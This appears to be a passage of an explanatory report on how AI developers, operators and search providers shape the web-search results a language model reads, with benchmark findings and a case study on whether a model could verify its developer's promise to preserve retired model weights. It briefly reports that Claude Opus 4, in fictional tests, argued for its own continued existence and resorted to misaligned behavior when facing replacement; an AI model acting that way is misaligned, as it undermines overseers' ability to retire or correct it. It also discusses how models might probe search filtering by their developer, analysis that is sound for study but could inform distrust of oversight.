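# How an AI developer can shape what a model sees when it searches the web

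## From a model's query to its context window

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from text gathered up to a cutoff date. For later events, and for details that the training text covered thinly, many rely on web search. The model writes a query, a search service looks for matching pages, and the model receives some of their text to use in its answer. Several layers of software sit between the query and that text, and whoever runs a layer can change what the model reads. With a hosted search tool, the company that trained the model has much of that power.

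A model's web search involves four parties. The developer trains the model and usually runs a search tool for it, as Anthropic does for Claude and OpenAI does for its GPT models. The operator is a business or person who builds a product on the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The user types questions into that product. The search provider answers the model's query from its index, and may be the developer or another company.

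### The tool call

A model produces its output from the text in its context window, which is all the text it can read at that point. In an ordinary chat, the window holds the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or the operator, followed by the conversation so far. The model has no connection to the internet. To search the web, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its input. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software picks up the call, runs the search and inserts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. If that software leaves a page out, the page can affect the answer only through what the model learned of it in training.

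When a request includes tools, Anthropic also automatically adds a special system prompt, so the developer puts text in the context window even when an operator has designed the rest of the product. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and behavior Anthropic intends for Claude, puts search results in a separate class of "conversational inputs". Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, rather than obey them as it might obey an operator.

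### Who runs the search

In developer-run search, the operator switches the tool on in its request and the developer's servers do the rest. Operators can cap the number of searches, list sites to allow or block, and provide the user's approximate location, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. One request can trigger several searches in a row, with the model reading each batch of results and writing the next query, before the operator receives a response. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the operator can see each call and its result but does not execute the calls.

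In operator-run search, the operator writes a description of the tool, the model writes a call that fits the description, and the operator's own code runs the search and returns the result. The model receives the description and the result but doesn't see the code. Anthropic's *Search results* specifies a format with a source, a title and one or more blocks of text, all filled in by the operator. The source can be a web address or any other stable string. Anthropic advises operators to make titles match the content, but the format doesn't check that they do. The documented use is benign, with a company letting Claude search and cite its own manuals. An operator could also use the format to put altered text under a newspaper's address, and nothing in the result would show that the text had been changed.

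In operator-run search, the developer still supplies the model and the extra system prompt, but the operator chooses the search provider, the filters and the excerpts. In developer-run search, the developer makes those choices, except for the few settings it lets the operator control.

### One result, field by field

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample search for the birth date of Claude Shannon, the mathematician. Claude first writes a sentence announcing the search and then a call with the query "claude shannon birth date". The result that comes back has four fields of interest:

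- the URL, here that of Shannon's Wikipedia article;
- the title, "Claude Shannon - Wikipedia";
- the page age, which Anthropic defines as the time of the site's last update, here April 30, 2025;
- the encrypted content, a long string of characters that the operator cannot read.

Claude then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a citation. The citation repeats the URL and title and quotes at most 150 characters of the cited text. In the sample, the quote ends partway through a list of Shannon's professions. It supports the date but doesn't mention Petoskey, so someone who has only the citation cannot tell whether the town came from the page or from Claude's training.

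If the conversation continues, the operator must send the encrypted field back exactly as it arrived, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it to restore the results in Claude's context window. If the field is missing or altered, the request fails. This stops the operator from reading or quietly editing what a developer-run search returned. Anthropic gives no reason for the encryption on that page, but it could be an ordinary commercial one, such as a search provider's terms on reuse. The operator can open the Wikipedia article but cannot confirm which parts of it reached Claude, or in what form. The sample records 6,039 input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for what was presumably a one-line question. That count also covers the tool's definition and instructions, so it is only a rough hint of how much text the model may read beyond the 150 characters in the citation.

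For a basic developer-run search, then, the three parties have different views of the same event:

| | Model | API caller (operator) | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Writes it | Reads it in the call | Sees it if the product shows it |
| URL, title, page age | Reads them | Reads them | Sees them if the product shows them |
| Text from the page | Reads it | Holds an encrypted copy | Does not receive it |
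| Citation | Attaches it to the answer | Reads up to 150 characters | Sees it if the product shows it |
| Operator's system prompt | Reads it | Writes it | Often cannot see it |

In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the caller may receive results that never entered the context window, because code that Claude writes can filter them out first. OpenAI's record of a search will "usually (but not always)" include the queries. On request, the caller also gets the complete list of URLs that the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations in the answer.

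### The six control points

A control point is a stage between query and context window where someone can change what the model will read. In the order in which a query meets them, they are:

1. Query rewriting: software replaces or expands the query before it goes to the search provider.
2. Search provider: someone decides whose index will answer, and in March 2025 Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, reported that Anthropic had added Brave Search to its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that process data for it.
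3. Filters: rules remove some of the pages that the provider returned or prevent it from returning them, for instance by means of a list of domains.
4. Ranking: a scoring step puts the remaining pages in order, often just before a cut to the top few.
5. Shortening: software passes on an excerpt of each page in place of the whole.
6. Instructions: text in the system prompt or around the results tells the model how to treat what it reads.

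Public documentation covers this list unevenly. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe domain lists that operators can set. OpenAI also lets operators adjust how much search text reaches the model and restrict a search to stored copies of pages. Anthropic's page on its search tool describes no way for operators to choose the search provider or to influence ranking, apart from setting the user's location. Someone still has to make those decisions, but a developer doesn't need to document settings that operators can't change.

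### How much a model could notice

Some interventions leave a trace in the context window and others do not. It helps to sort them into three grades.

An intervention is *stated* if text in the context window reports it. For example, if Claude calls the search tool directly more times than the operator's cap allows, it gets an error with the code "max_uses_exceeded", so Claude can see that the search ended because of a limit rather than a shortage of pages. An instruction in the system prompt to prefer certain sites is also stated.

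An intervention is *testable* if the model isn't told about it but could detect it through further searches. Suppose a blocklist excludes a newspaper. If the model knows from training that the paper ran a certain article, it can search for the exact headline and find that nothing from the paper ever comes back. That would be grounds for suspecting a blocklist but not proof, since the paper may keep search engines out itself.

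An intervention is *hidden* if it doesn't change the result of any search available to the model. The clearest example is removing a page that the model has no reason to believe exists, along with any page that mentions it.

The grade depends on the circumstances as well as on the control point. The same blocklist is stated if the system prompt describes it, testable if the model knows of a page on the blocked site, and hidden if it knows of none. The grade also depends on the format of the results. In Anthropic's tool, a search that succeeds but matches nothing returns an empty list. The tool's six error codes cover rate limits, invalid queries, overlong queries, oversized requests, the cap on searches and internal failures, but not filtering. A model that receives an empty list therefore cannot tell from it whether the web has nothing on the subject or a filter removed the matches. The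 result format doesn't identify the search provider either. Even Willison, a close observer outside the company, had to guess when Anthropic brought web search to its API, writing in *Introducing web search on the Anthropic API* that Brave was "presumably" still the provider.

### Checking a promise

For most questions, these details affect only the quality of an answer. They matter more when a model searches for independent reports on whether its developer has kept a promise to it. Anthropic made roughly this kind of promise on November 4, 2025. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) committed the company to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model, so a company that keeps them can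 run the model again later. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them.

One of the company's reasons concerns safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it resorted to misaligned behavior when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that gentler real circumstances will make such behavior less likely, but this can work only if the model believes the circumstances are real. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that a model's answers in the retirement interviews may likewise depend on its trust in the company.

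A model can learn of Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights through training, because the constitution repeats it. The constitution adds an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and an intention to look for a way to preserve them even if Anthropic ceases to exist. There is less evidence in the public record. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists more than a dozen retired models, including Claude Opus 4, which was retired on June 15, 2026. Requests to a retired model on Anthropic's API fail with a "not found" error, which would look the same whether Anthropic had stored the weights or erased them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers, which is good evidence that its weights survived. For most of the others, evidence would have to come from someone with inside knowledge, such as an auditor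 or a former employee, and a model would have to find it by searching.

If a model searched for evidence that Anthropic had kept its promise to preserve model weights, much of what it found would probably be commentary. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, described the promise as formalizing "what I assume and hope they were doing already". He is independent of the company, but he was stating an assumption and a hope, not reporting the results of an inspection. If someone published proof that Anthropic had deleted a model, a Claude model using Anthropic's search tool would see it only after it had passed through stages that Anthropic runs or for which it chose the supplier. Anthropic would then be running the channel through which the model examined Anthropic's own conduct. Anthropic's documentation describes no special treatment of pages about the company,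 and the worry is about what this arrangement permits, not about anything Anthropic is known to have done.

Researchers who want humans and AI systems to make credible agreements have run into the same difficulty. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that AIs are in a "very vulnerable epistemic position" because humans control so much of their memory and input. It considers whether a cryptographic signature could prove to a model that a message is honest, but notes that the model would probably need an outside tool to check the signature, and someone would have to protect that tool from tampering. A search tool is vulnerable to tampering too. In its constitution, Anthropic acknowledges "important asymmetries of information" between itself and Claude, and hopes to find ways to help Claude "trust us when it counts".

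Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a research note that its authors call rough, suggests that if companies adopt honesty policies early, years of public discussion will build up, which later models can find in their training data or online. The note acknowledges that a company could fake this discussion, but replies that advanced models may be able to tell real conversations from synthetic ones, or may think it unlikely that a company would go to such trouble. Both replies are reasonable answers to forgery but much weaker against omission. Inventing years of argument among strangers is a large and risky project, whereas a company can drop an address from a list of search results with a single line in a filter, and every page that remains is genuine.

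If a developer removed all criticism of itself from search results, a model could notice, since the model's training data would already contain plenty of that criticism. The removal of a single report would be harder to notice, particularly if the report appeared after the training data ends and few other sites covered it, because the model would have no headline to search for.

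## Whether a search runs and how the query is rewritten

In Anthropic's tool, Claude decides by default whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude should search for recent events, current prices and facts about organizations or people that may have changed, and answer from memory on mathematics, settled facts and creative writing. A question about whether a company has kept a promise belongs in the first group. But a model may not search if its training already gives it a confident answer, and then the later control points have no effect.

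Other parties can take the decision to search away from the model. In the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for operators, search is optional unless the operator requires it. OpenAI says the search model in an older interface always retrieves something from the web before it answers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, administrators can turn search off for a whole workspace or for people in particular roles, and ChatGPT then won't search even when a user asks it to. If a user has selected other connected sources, ChatGPT may consult those first and search the web only when they don't answer the question.

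Operators can leave search on but cap the number of searches, which they do in Anthropic's tool through max_uses. Anthropic estimates that finding a single fact typically takes one to three searches and a comparison can take ten or more, so a cap of five is usually enough for a single fact but may cut a comparison short. Failed searches count toward the cap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has its own limit of 200 searches in an interactive session. According to Anthropic's tool reference, when a session reaches that limit, Claude gets a notice to continue with what it has gathered and to ask the user for a higher limit if it needs more.

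A model can easily detect limits like these, because the notice and the error for exceeding max_uses both appear in its context window. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, found that Claude Code hides its search tool on cloud platforms that don't support it, so Claude can tell that it has no way to search, but not why. A cap of one or two searches also makes filtering harder to detect, because a model that suspects a filter can test for it only by running more searches.

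### Instructions about when to search

A developer can also influence the decision through the system prompt, which Anthropic says can encourage Claude to search more readily or to prefer answering directly. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page, includes an English system prompt for the Claude chat apps. That prompt has Claude look up the product label before giving a dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child, and give no figure from memory if it can't search. It also describes Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 under US export controls, and has Claude check for newer information when it can search.

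The prompt instructs Claude to answer product or account questions by saying that it doesn't know and pointing to Anthropic's support site. Its examples are message limits, pricing, how-to questions "or anything related to Claude or Anthropic". Read broadly, that last phrase would send a question about Anthropic's conduct to Anthropic's own website, but a narrow reading, limited to product and account questions, fits the other examples better. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published versions are ones used in some chats with web search turned off, so Claude couldn't have looked up the answers in those chats anyway.

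Anthropic does not publish the versions of the system prompt it uses when search is on. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule he couldn't find in its published prompt. According to the model's reply, its context also held blocks of instructions for whichever features were enabled, among them "web search and citation guidelines". A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one matches what Anthropic has said. Outsiders can therefore read only the version of the chat apps' instructions on when to search that was written for chats where Claude can't search.

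### How a question becomes a query

In the simplest design, such as Anthropic's basic search tool, the model writes its own query. In the Claude Shannon example, the documentation labels Claude's wording as "the search query used", and Anthropic describes no later rewriting.

In another design, a separate component (a second model or a set of rules) turns the user's question into a query, and the answering model may receive only the results. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT search "typically rewrites your query into one or more targeted queries" when it uses an outside search provider. The page doesn't specify whether the answering model does this rewriting. A user would see no difference, but a model that didn't write the query may not have access to its wording.

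Rewriting often includes splitting one question into several queries. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks "what's the latest on the development of drugs that target CCR8 for cancer?" (CCR8 is a protein found on some immune cells.) ChatGPT might first send "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, "CHS-114 conference 2025". The first query drops "latest", "target" and "cancer" and adds "immunotherapy" and a year. These are sensible guesses about what the researcher wants, but each affects which pages the search favors. Adding the year, for instance, favors pages that mention 2025 over a review from 2024. The second query contains a name the researcher never typed, which presumably came from the first results. Anything that distorts the first results can therefore distort later queries.

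The software may also add facts about the user to the query. If someone asks for good restaurants nearby and ChatGPT places their IP address in the San Francisco area, the query may become "top restaurants San Francisco". With ChatGPT's memory feature on, a saved note that the user is vegan can change it to "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". With Anthropic's search tool, the operator instead gives a city, region, country or time zone in a separate setting, so the location can affect the results without appearing in Claude's query. Anthropic doesn't state on its page about the tool whether Claude sees this setting.

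This mechanism is clearly useful for restaurant searches, but on a contested subject it could give two people different evidence in reply to the same question. For example, a saved note that a user works for a particular AI company could add that company's name to a query about safety records. This use is possible but undocumented, and OpenAI's own examples all concern local results.

### Why developers rewrite queries

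Some questions make no sense to a search engine as typed. For "What did the second one cost?", the rewritten query has to include the subject from earlier in the conversation. Rewriting can also protect privacy by leaving out personal details that the user mentioned in passing. But it can reveal them too. In the vegan example, the provider receives a dietary preference that the user didn't type in that message, though not the user's name. OpenAI says that it doesn't send outside providers the user's IP address or any account information.

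Cost is another reason. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, and the results count as input tokens, both while Claude keeps searching and in later turns of the conversation. A well-chosen first query can save the operator money on both searches and tokens.

The main benefit is better recall: the search finds the relevant page more often. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (Vohra, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this on 600 questions from HybridQA, a dataset that pairs each question with a table whose cells link to Wikipedia passages. The answer to each of the 600 questions is in one of the linked passages and not in the table. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each read the question and the table and wrote a search query. The researchers then ran the queries on a fixed collection of 286,270 passages using BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by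 the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

With the original question as the query, the passage that the dataset links to the answer appeared in the top five results 18.3% of the time. With the models' rewritten queries, it appeared 66.7% of the time for Claude, 74.0% for GPT and 64.5% for Gemini. With the original question, two neural methods, which compare texts by learned representations and not just by shared words, found the passage about as rarely as BM25 did, and the best combination of methods found it only 35.8% of the time.

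A live search tool would probably show a smaller gap. The researchers kept only questions that do not name the linked item, which puts the original wording at a disadvantage. The models had also read the whole table, where the name does appear, so part of the gain came from extra information rather than better phrasing. Even so, with the collection and the formula unchanged, rewriting the query brought the passage into the top five for roughly half of the questions.

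Whether a search returned the passage also affected the answers. In 903 cases, the question and its rewrite were each used as a search, and only one of the two returned the passage. Models gave exactly the right answer 29.3 percentage points more often when they had it. The two sets of results also differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a deletion test with Gemini on 64 cases picked because the passage had seemed decisive earlier. Removing it lowered the rate of exact answers by 77.6 percentage points, while removing another passage of similar length made little difference. The 77.6-point drop applies only to these selected cases, not to search in general.

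The same study shows that a rewritten query also reflects the model's guess about what the user wants. Each model named the page it predicted would lead to the answer, and in 329 of 1,792 usable records that page differed from the one in the dataset. A BM25 search with the original question returned the model's page in 97 of those 329 records and the dataset's page in 47. Searching with the page name the model had written returned the model's page in 256 records, but the dataset's page still in only 47. The researchers didn't judge which page was the better evidence in each case.

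### The query written and the query executed

When a model writes its own query, the query is in its context window, and the results may repeat it. Shilkov found that the text Claude Code returns to Claude opens with the query from the call, followed by titles and links. According to Anthropic's tool reference, one call may run up to eight searches behind the scenes, "refining the search internally before returning results", and the output is only titles and URLs. Claude's context therefore may not contain the queries that the search service ran, although the repeated query can make it look as if the search ran as written. Anthropic documents this openly, and the likely purpose is to get better results.

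OpenAI's record of a search sometimes lacks the queries, and OpenAI doesn't explain when or why. In those cases, an operator or auditor can't compare the queries with the user's question.

If a component changes a query without reporting it, the model can at best test for the change. The obvious test is a known-item search, in which the model searches for the exact title of a page it has reason to believe exists. Vohra and colleagues measured how often such searches fail without interference. For 1,463 records in which the model and the dataset agreed on the page, they used the page's title as the query. BM25, searching only the body text, left the page out of the top five results 26.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the best combination of methods. One failed title search is therefore weak evidence of tampering under the first method and much stronger evidence under the second, but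 a model usually doesn't know which kind of method it is using.

A component could also overwrite the query in the context window, so that the model appeared to have written the altered words. To detect the change, the model would have to recognize that it had not written them, and that ability would need to be tested in separate experiments.

### What two missing words can do

Suppose a model wants to know whether anyone outside Anthropic has checked that the company still stores the weights of its retired models. It writes the query "independent audit Anthropic retired model weights". A rewriting component that favors short queries treats the first two words as filler and sends "Anthropic retired model weights". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the search engine gives a page one point for each query word it contains and returns the three pages with the most points. The index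 holds four pages on the subject, all invented for this example:

| Page | Query words it contains | Score for the query as written | Score for the query as executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement | Anthropic, retired, model, weights | 4 | 4 |
| News story about the announcement | Anthropic, retired, model, weights | 4 | 4 |
| Blog post about the announcement | Anthropic, retired, model, weights | 4 | 4 |
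| Auditor's report, which uses "deprecated" for "retired" | independent, audit, Anthropic, model, weights | 5 | 3 |

The auditor's report ranks first for the query as written but last for the query as executed, too low to be included in the results. If the component drops only "independent" or only "audit", all four pages tie, and the engine's tie-breaking rule determines whether the report is included.

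After the rewrite, the model receives three genuine, relevant pages that all trace back to the company's own announcement. It could reasonably conclude that nobody has done an audit. Real search engines are less crude than this one. A neural method might still find the report from the shorter query, because the query and the report are close in meaning. BM25 would give "audit" extra weight if the word were rare in the index, so dropping it would lower the report's score even more.

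The model could try again with other words, such as "auditor report Anthropic weight storage", but a component that drops "audit" may drop "auditor" too. It could also search for a known audit, such as one of a large bank, and check whether it appears. This test would help if the component dropped "audit" from every query. But if it dropped the word only from queries that name the developer, the bank's audit would still appear and the test would miss the problem. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a rule of that kind. A general preference for short queries could also hide the report by accident.

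## The choice of search provider and index

Even a well-written query can return only pages that the search provider has already stored. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how search engines usually store them. Programs called crawlers discover pages through links and site maps, and an indexer records which words each page contains, how often and where. The resulting index works much like the one at the back of a book. Some newer providers instead build a neural index, which stores each page's meaning as a list of numbers.

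Suppose the auditor from the earlier example publishes the report on Anthropic's retired models on a new website that no crawler has visited. The query "independent audit Anthropic retired model weights" reaches the provider unchanged, and the report matches it better than any other page does. But the report isn't in the provider's index, so the provider returns Anthropic's announcement and the commentary on it. Rewording the query wouldn't help. The model could learn of the report only from an indexed page that mentions it. If that page gave the address, a model with a tool for opening pages could try to read the report.

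Coverage differs between providers, partly because crawling the web is expensive. According to a16z's *Search Wars Episode 2*, Exa has deployed 144 H200 chips to build a neural database, and Parallel adds millions of pages to its index every day. Tavily and Valyu crawl less often and use trained models to determine when to recrawl a page. These descriptions come from a venture capital firm and don't measure any provider's coverage. But if providers crawl on different schedules, a report published this week may appear in one index before another.

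### Who decides what a search can reach

In developer-run search, the developer chooses the provider. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) describes a mix of outside search providers and content that partners supply directly. For its business and university customers, OpenAI names Bing as the search engine that may receive ChatGPT's queries. ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces don't use Bing or the specialized providers that supply results such as weather and sports. In describing this exception, OpenAI doesn't say which index these workspaces use instead or why they differ, though the sensitivity of medical data is a plausible reason. A hospital employee and a bank employee may therefore reach different sets of pages through ChatGPT search.

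Content from partners can reach a model without passing through a general search engine's index. In its announcement, OpenAI named Associated Press, Reuters, the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde*, News Corp and others as publisher partners that gave feedback on the product, but didn't specify which of them supply articles for search or whether those articles get any preference. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT favored Reuters and Associated Press more than Google and Bing did. They didn't test whether the partnerships explained this, and it may simply be that news agencies are natural sources for factual questions. A developer could use partner feeds to give its business partners' coverage of the developer more weight than other coverage, but nothing in the announcement or the study indicates that OpenAI does so.

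Site owners also influence what a search can find. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that asks particular crawlers to stay away, tag a page with a request that search engines not list it, or refuse a crawler's requests outright. OpenAI says that any website or publisher can choose to appear in ChatGPT search. If a newspaper blocks a developer's crawler, perhaps in a copyright dispute, the newspaper's reporting on that developer may become harder for the developer's models to find, even though the developer has removed nothing.

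The last choice is whether a search covers the current web or saved copies. In OpenAI's *Web search*, operators choose between a live mode, which is the default, and a cached mode, which searches saved content without accessing the live internet. Some restricted ChatGPT workspaces may also get cached results instead of live ones. Security is a likely reason, because a model that can't contact outside sites can't be tricked into sending them confidential data. But saved copies can be out of date. If the provider saved them before the auditor published its report, no cached search will find it. A saved copy can also preserve a statement that its owner later changed or deleted.

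Saved copies can work well when they include the pages a task needs. Deep Research Bench (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 89 multi-step research tasks with a large frozen collection of web pages called RetroSearch. Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to complete a task, performed comparably on the frozen collection and the live web. Epoch AI, a research organization, explains that the snapshot keeps conditions consistent for models tested at different times. People had already worked out the answers to these tasks, so we can infer little from this result about how cached search would handle a report published after the snapshot.

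### A new provider behind the same tool

OpenAI's cached mode changes what a search can find without changing the tool's name, web_search. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, allows larger changes. Organizations can run it with a Claude model hosted by another company, and Anthropic lets them choose Brave, Tavily, Exa or their own server as the search service. Switching among the first three requires little more than a new access key and one changed word in a configuration file. An organization's own server receives the search terms and returns results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. Claude Desktop uses at most ten results and cuts each snippet to 600 characters. The format has no field that identifies the index the results came from.

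An organization can also redirect searches at a gateway, a program that passes requests between the application and the company hosting the model. Anthropic describes a gateway that intercepts the model's request for web_search_20250305, a version of Anthropic's own search tool, and runs the search on whatever service the organization has set up. If the gateway also translates between different companies' API formats, it has to return the results in the same kinds of blocks that Anthropic's tool uses, so the model receives another service's results in the format of the tool it called. The documented purpose is to keep the organization's search key on the gateway and off employees' devices.

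Organizations can do the same with Web Fetch, the tool Claude uses to open a particular address. They can have their own server fetch every page, and according to Anthropic, "Claude and users still see Web Fetch". This lets an organization decide which hosts its employees' sessions can reach, including private ones. Someone could also program the server to return altered text for certain addresses, so opening those pages would not be a reliable way to check search results. Anthropic documents the replacement but not this use of it.

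The search provider can sometimes change without anyone altering a setting. OpenRouter, a company that gives operators access to many developers' models through one API, also lets them choose a search engine. An automatic option tries the model developer's own search first and falls back on a third party, according to *Live Web Search Benchmarks*, an OpenRouter blog post by Patel that circulates in an unofficial copy. Two identical requests could therefore go to different indexes.

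These switches are all documented, and operators control them. But a developer that runs its own search tool can change providers without asking operators.

### How much the provider matters

OpenRouter's *HLE* reports a 2026 test that kept the model fixed and varied the search provider. It uses 2,158 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark written by subject experts. The model reads excerpts from search results but can't open pages, and a second model grades its final answer. Limited to one search turn, Claude Opus 5 answered 75.3% of its questions correctly using Perplexity, 68.5% using Exa and 60.1% using Parallel.

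The 15-point spread is less certain than it looks, because no run with a listed sample size used close to all 2,158 questions. Perplexity's one-turn score is based on 93 questions, which gives a 95% range of about 65.6% to 82.9% using the Wilson interval, a standard method. The same method reproduces the only range OpenRouter publishes on that page, which is 67.4% to 85.0% for the top scorer, Perplexity with 25 turns, which got 65 of 84 questions right. OpenRouter lists sample sizes for only the ten highest-scoring configurations, which don't include Exa or Parallel at one turn.

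Exa's score falls inside that range. Parallel's falls below it, but if Parallel's sample was about 100 questions, its range would run from about 50% to 69%, and the two ranges would overlap. With a sample of 595, the size of Parallel's 25-turn run, they would not. OpenRouter treats differences with overlapping ranges as unresolved. Perplexity's score with Opus 5 dropped to 71.7% at five turns before rising to 77.4% at 25, which looks like noise. But the three providers came in the same order when OpenRouter tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with one turn, which is a hint that the order is real.

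OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* reports a companion test on questions about facts that are hard to locate online, with larger samples at the highest budget. For Claude Opus 5, the results were:

| Provider | Humanity's Last Exam, 1 turn | BrowseComp, 1 turn | BrowseComp, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 75.3% (93 questions) | 35.8% | 89.0% (573 questions) |
| Exa | 68.5% | 29.4% | 82.2% (567 questions) |
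| Parallel | 60.1% | 30.8% | 86.3% (820 questions) |

At 25 turns, Perplexity's published range is 86.2% to 91.3%, which just includes Parallel's score. Exa's Wilson range is about 78.8% to 85.1%, entirely below Perplexity's. That makes the difference between Perplexity and Exa harder to attribute to chance, although the unequal sample sizes mean the providers weren't tested on identical sets of questions. Parallel came last on Humanity's Last Exam but beat Exa here. On DeepSearchQA, where a correct answer must list every item the question asks for, OpenRouter found that Parallel led with 77.0%. No provider scored highest on every benchmark, and the search budget mattered more than the provider. With Perplexity, going from one turn to 25 raised Opus 5's BrowseComp score by 53 percentage points.

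OpenRouter has a commercial interest in these tests, since it offers its customers a choice among the engines it compares and benefits if they think the choice matters. That interest doesn't obviously favor one engine over another, and OpenRouter publishes its data for others to use. A more basic limitation is that each provider has its own index, ranking and excerpts, and a low score could come from any of these.

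In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the same 100 hard questions with Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl, using the same tool for opening pages each time. The model answered 25, 25 and 26 questions correctly, respectively. But with Brave, the search results themselves contained support for the correct answer on 30 questions, compared with 16 for each of the others. Longer excerpts may explain part of Brave's lead, since its results had a median of 7,810 tokens per question, compared with 5,911 for Tavily and 2,704 for Firecrawl.

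The model also got different questions right with different providers. It answered 44 of the 100 correctly with at least one provider, but no more than 26 with any single one. Selvam and Ghosh ran each provider only once, and some of this variation would appear even with the same provider every time, because a model's searches and answers change from run to run. Still, equal accuracy on a test doesn't show that two providers give a model the same evidence. A developer could switch to a cheaper provider, see no change in benchmark scores, and not realize that the model had lost access to particular sources.

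A model may be more or less accurate with its developer's own search tool than with another setup. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of models' ability to find recent news, compared two models' official search APIs with a setup built by the researchers. GPT-5.2's accuracy improved by 16% with OpenAI's search, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 42% with Anthropic's. The cause could be the underlying search engine, the instructions, the search budget or the model's familiarity with the tools. The researchers could only speculate, because they could see so little of how the official tools work.

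### The same pages with a different retriever

When a page doesn't appear in live search results, outsiders can't easily tell whether the provider lacks it or has it but didn't return it. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ruled out missing evidence by building a closed collection of 100,195 documents that includes evidence for 830 BrowseComp questions. They then changed only the retriever, the method that picks documents from the collection. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, the word-matching formula from the rewriting study, and 70.1% with the neural retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With the same change, Claude Opus 4 rose from 15.5% to 36.1%.

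Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question instead of having it search. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25, so most of its failures with BM25 came from not finding the documents.

Later results show that the gap between retrievers depends heavily on configuration. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) used the same collection but tuned BM25 for long documents, retrieved up to 1,000 documents per search and gave the model separate tools for browsing results and reading pages. GPT-5 then scored 74.6% with BM25, slightly above the 73.0% that the original runs with the neural retriever scored under the paper's grader. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%. The paper changed several things at once, so it doesn't establish which kind of retriever is better. But an operator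 who knows only whether a tool uses BM25 or a neural method can't infer much about how often it will miss a page.

Another benchmark, *SAGE* (2026), found that BM25 outperformed neural retrievers. One proposed explanation is that the neural index in *BrowseComp-Plus* covered only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, while BM25 covered the full text. Cutting documents short can help when answers come early, because it removes distracting text, but it can also remove the answer. If the finding that Anthropic had deleted a model's weights appeared only near the end of the auditor's long report, this kind of index would omit it.

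Chen and colleagues also expanded the collection to about 9.8 million documents, keeping all the original evidence. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a weaker open model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural retriever but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. These are small changes to low scores, but they show that a larger index isn't automatically better, since new pages can push old ones out of the top results.

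Some pages are missing from the collection. The researchers dropped 137 questions because they couldn't download every page that a model had cited as evidence, either for technical reasons or because the model had made up the address. They knew about these gaps because they had started from a list of addresses, which a model searching the finished collection doesn't have.

### Sources that ordinary search doesn't show

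An AI search engine can also reach sources that a person using Google would probably miss. Zhang and colleagues sent 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that 37% of domains appeared only in the AI services' citations. The paper's introduction describes this as a share of the domains in AI results, but its detailed analysis appears to count all domains found by either kind of service, with 38% common to both. On the second reading, about half of the domains that the AI services cited were absent from the Google and Bing results.

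Google and Bing may still have had those sites in their indexes. The researchers collected only the first page of ordinary results, so they counted a site on page two as absent. Their own explanation for the difference is that the AI services may have split a question into several queries. The domains differed substantially even among Google's own Search, AI Mode and Gemini. The study shows that ordinary search results are a poor guide to what an AI service will cite, but it can't separate the effect of the index from the effects of rewriting queries and ranking results.

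An AI service can draw on a wide variety of sites across many queries but still cite few in any one answer. The AI services cited an average of 4.3 web addresses per response, while Google and Bing returned 10.3. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that the search engines behind several chatbots return few results and strongly favor certain domains. If only a few sites cover a story about a developer, a model could miss it only because its search provider favors other sites.

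### What the model can see of the choice

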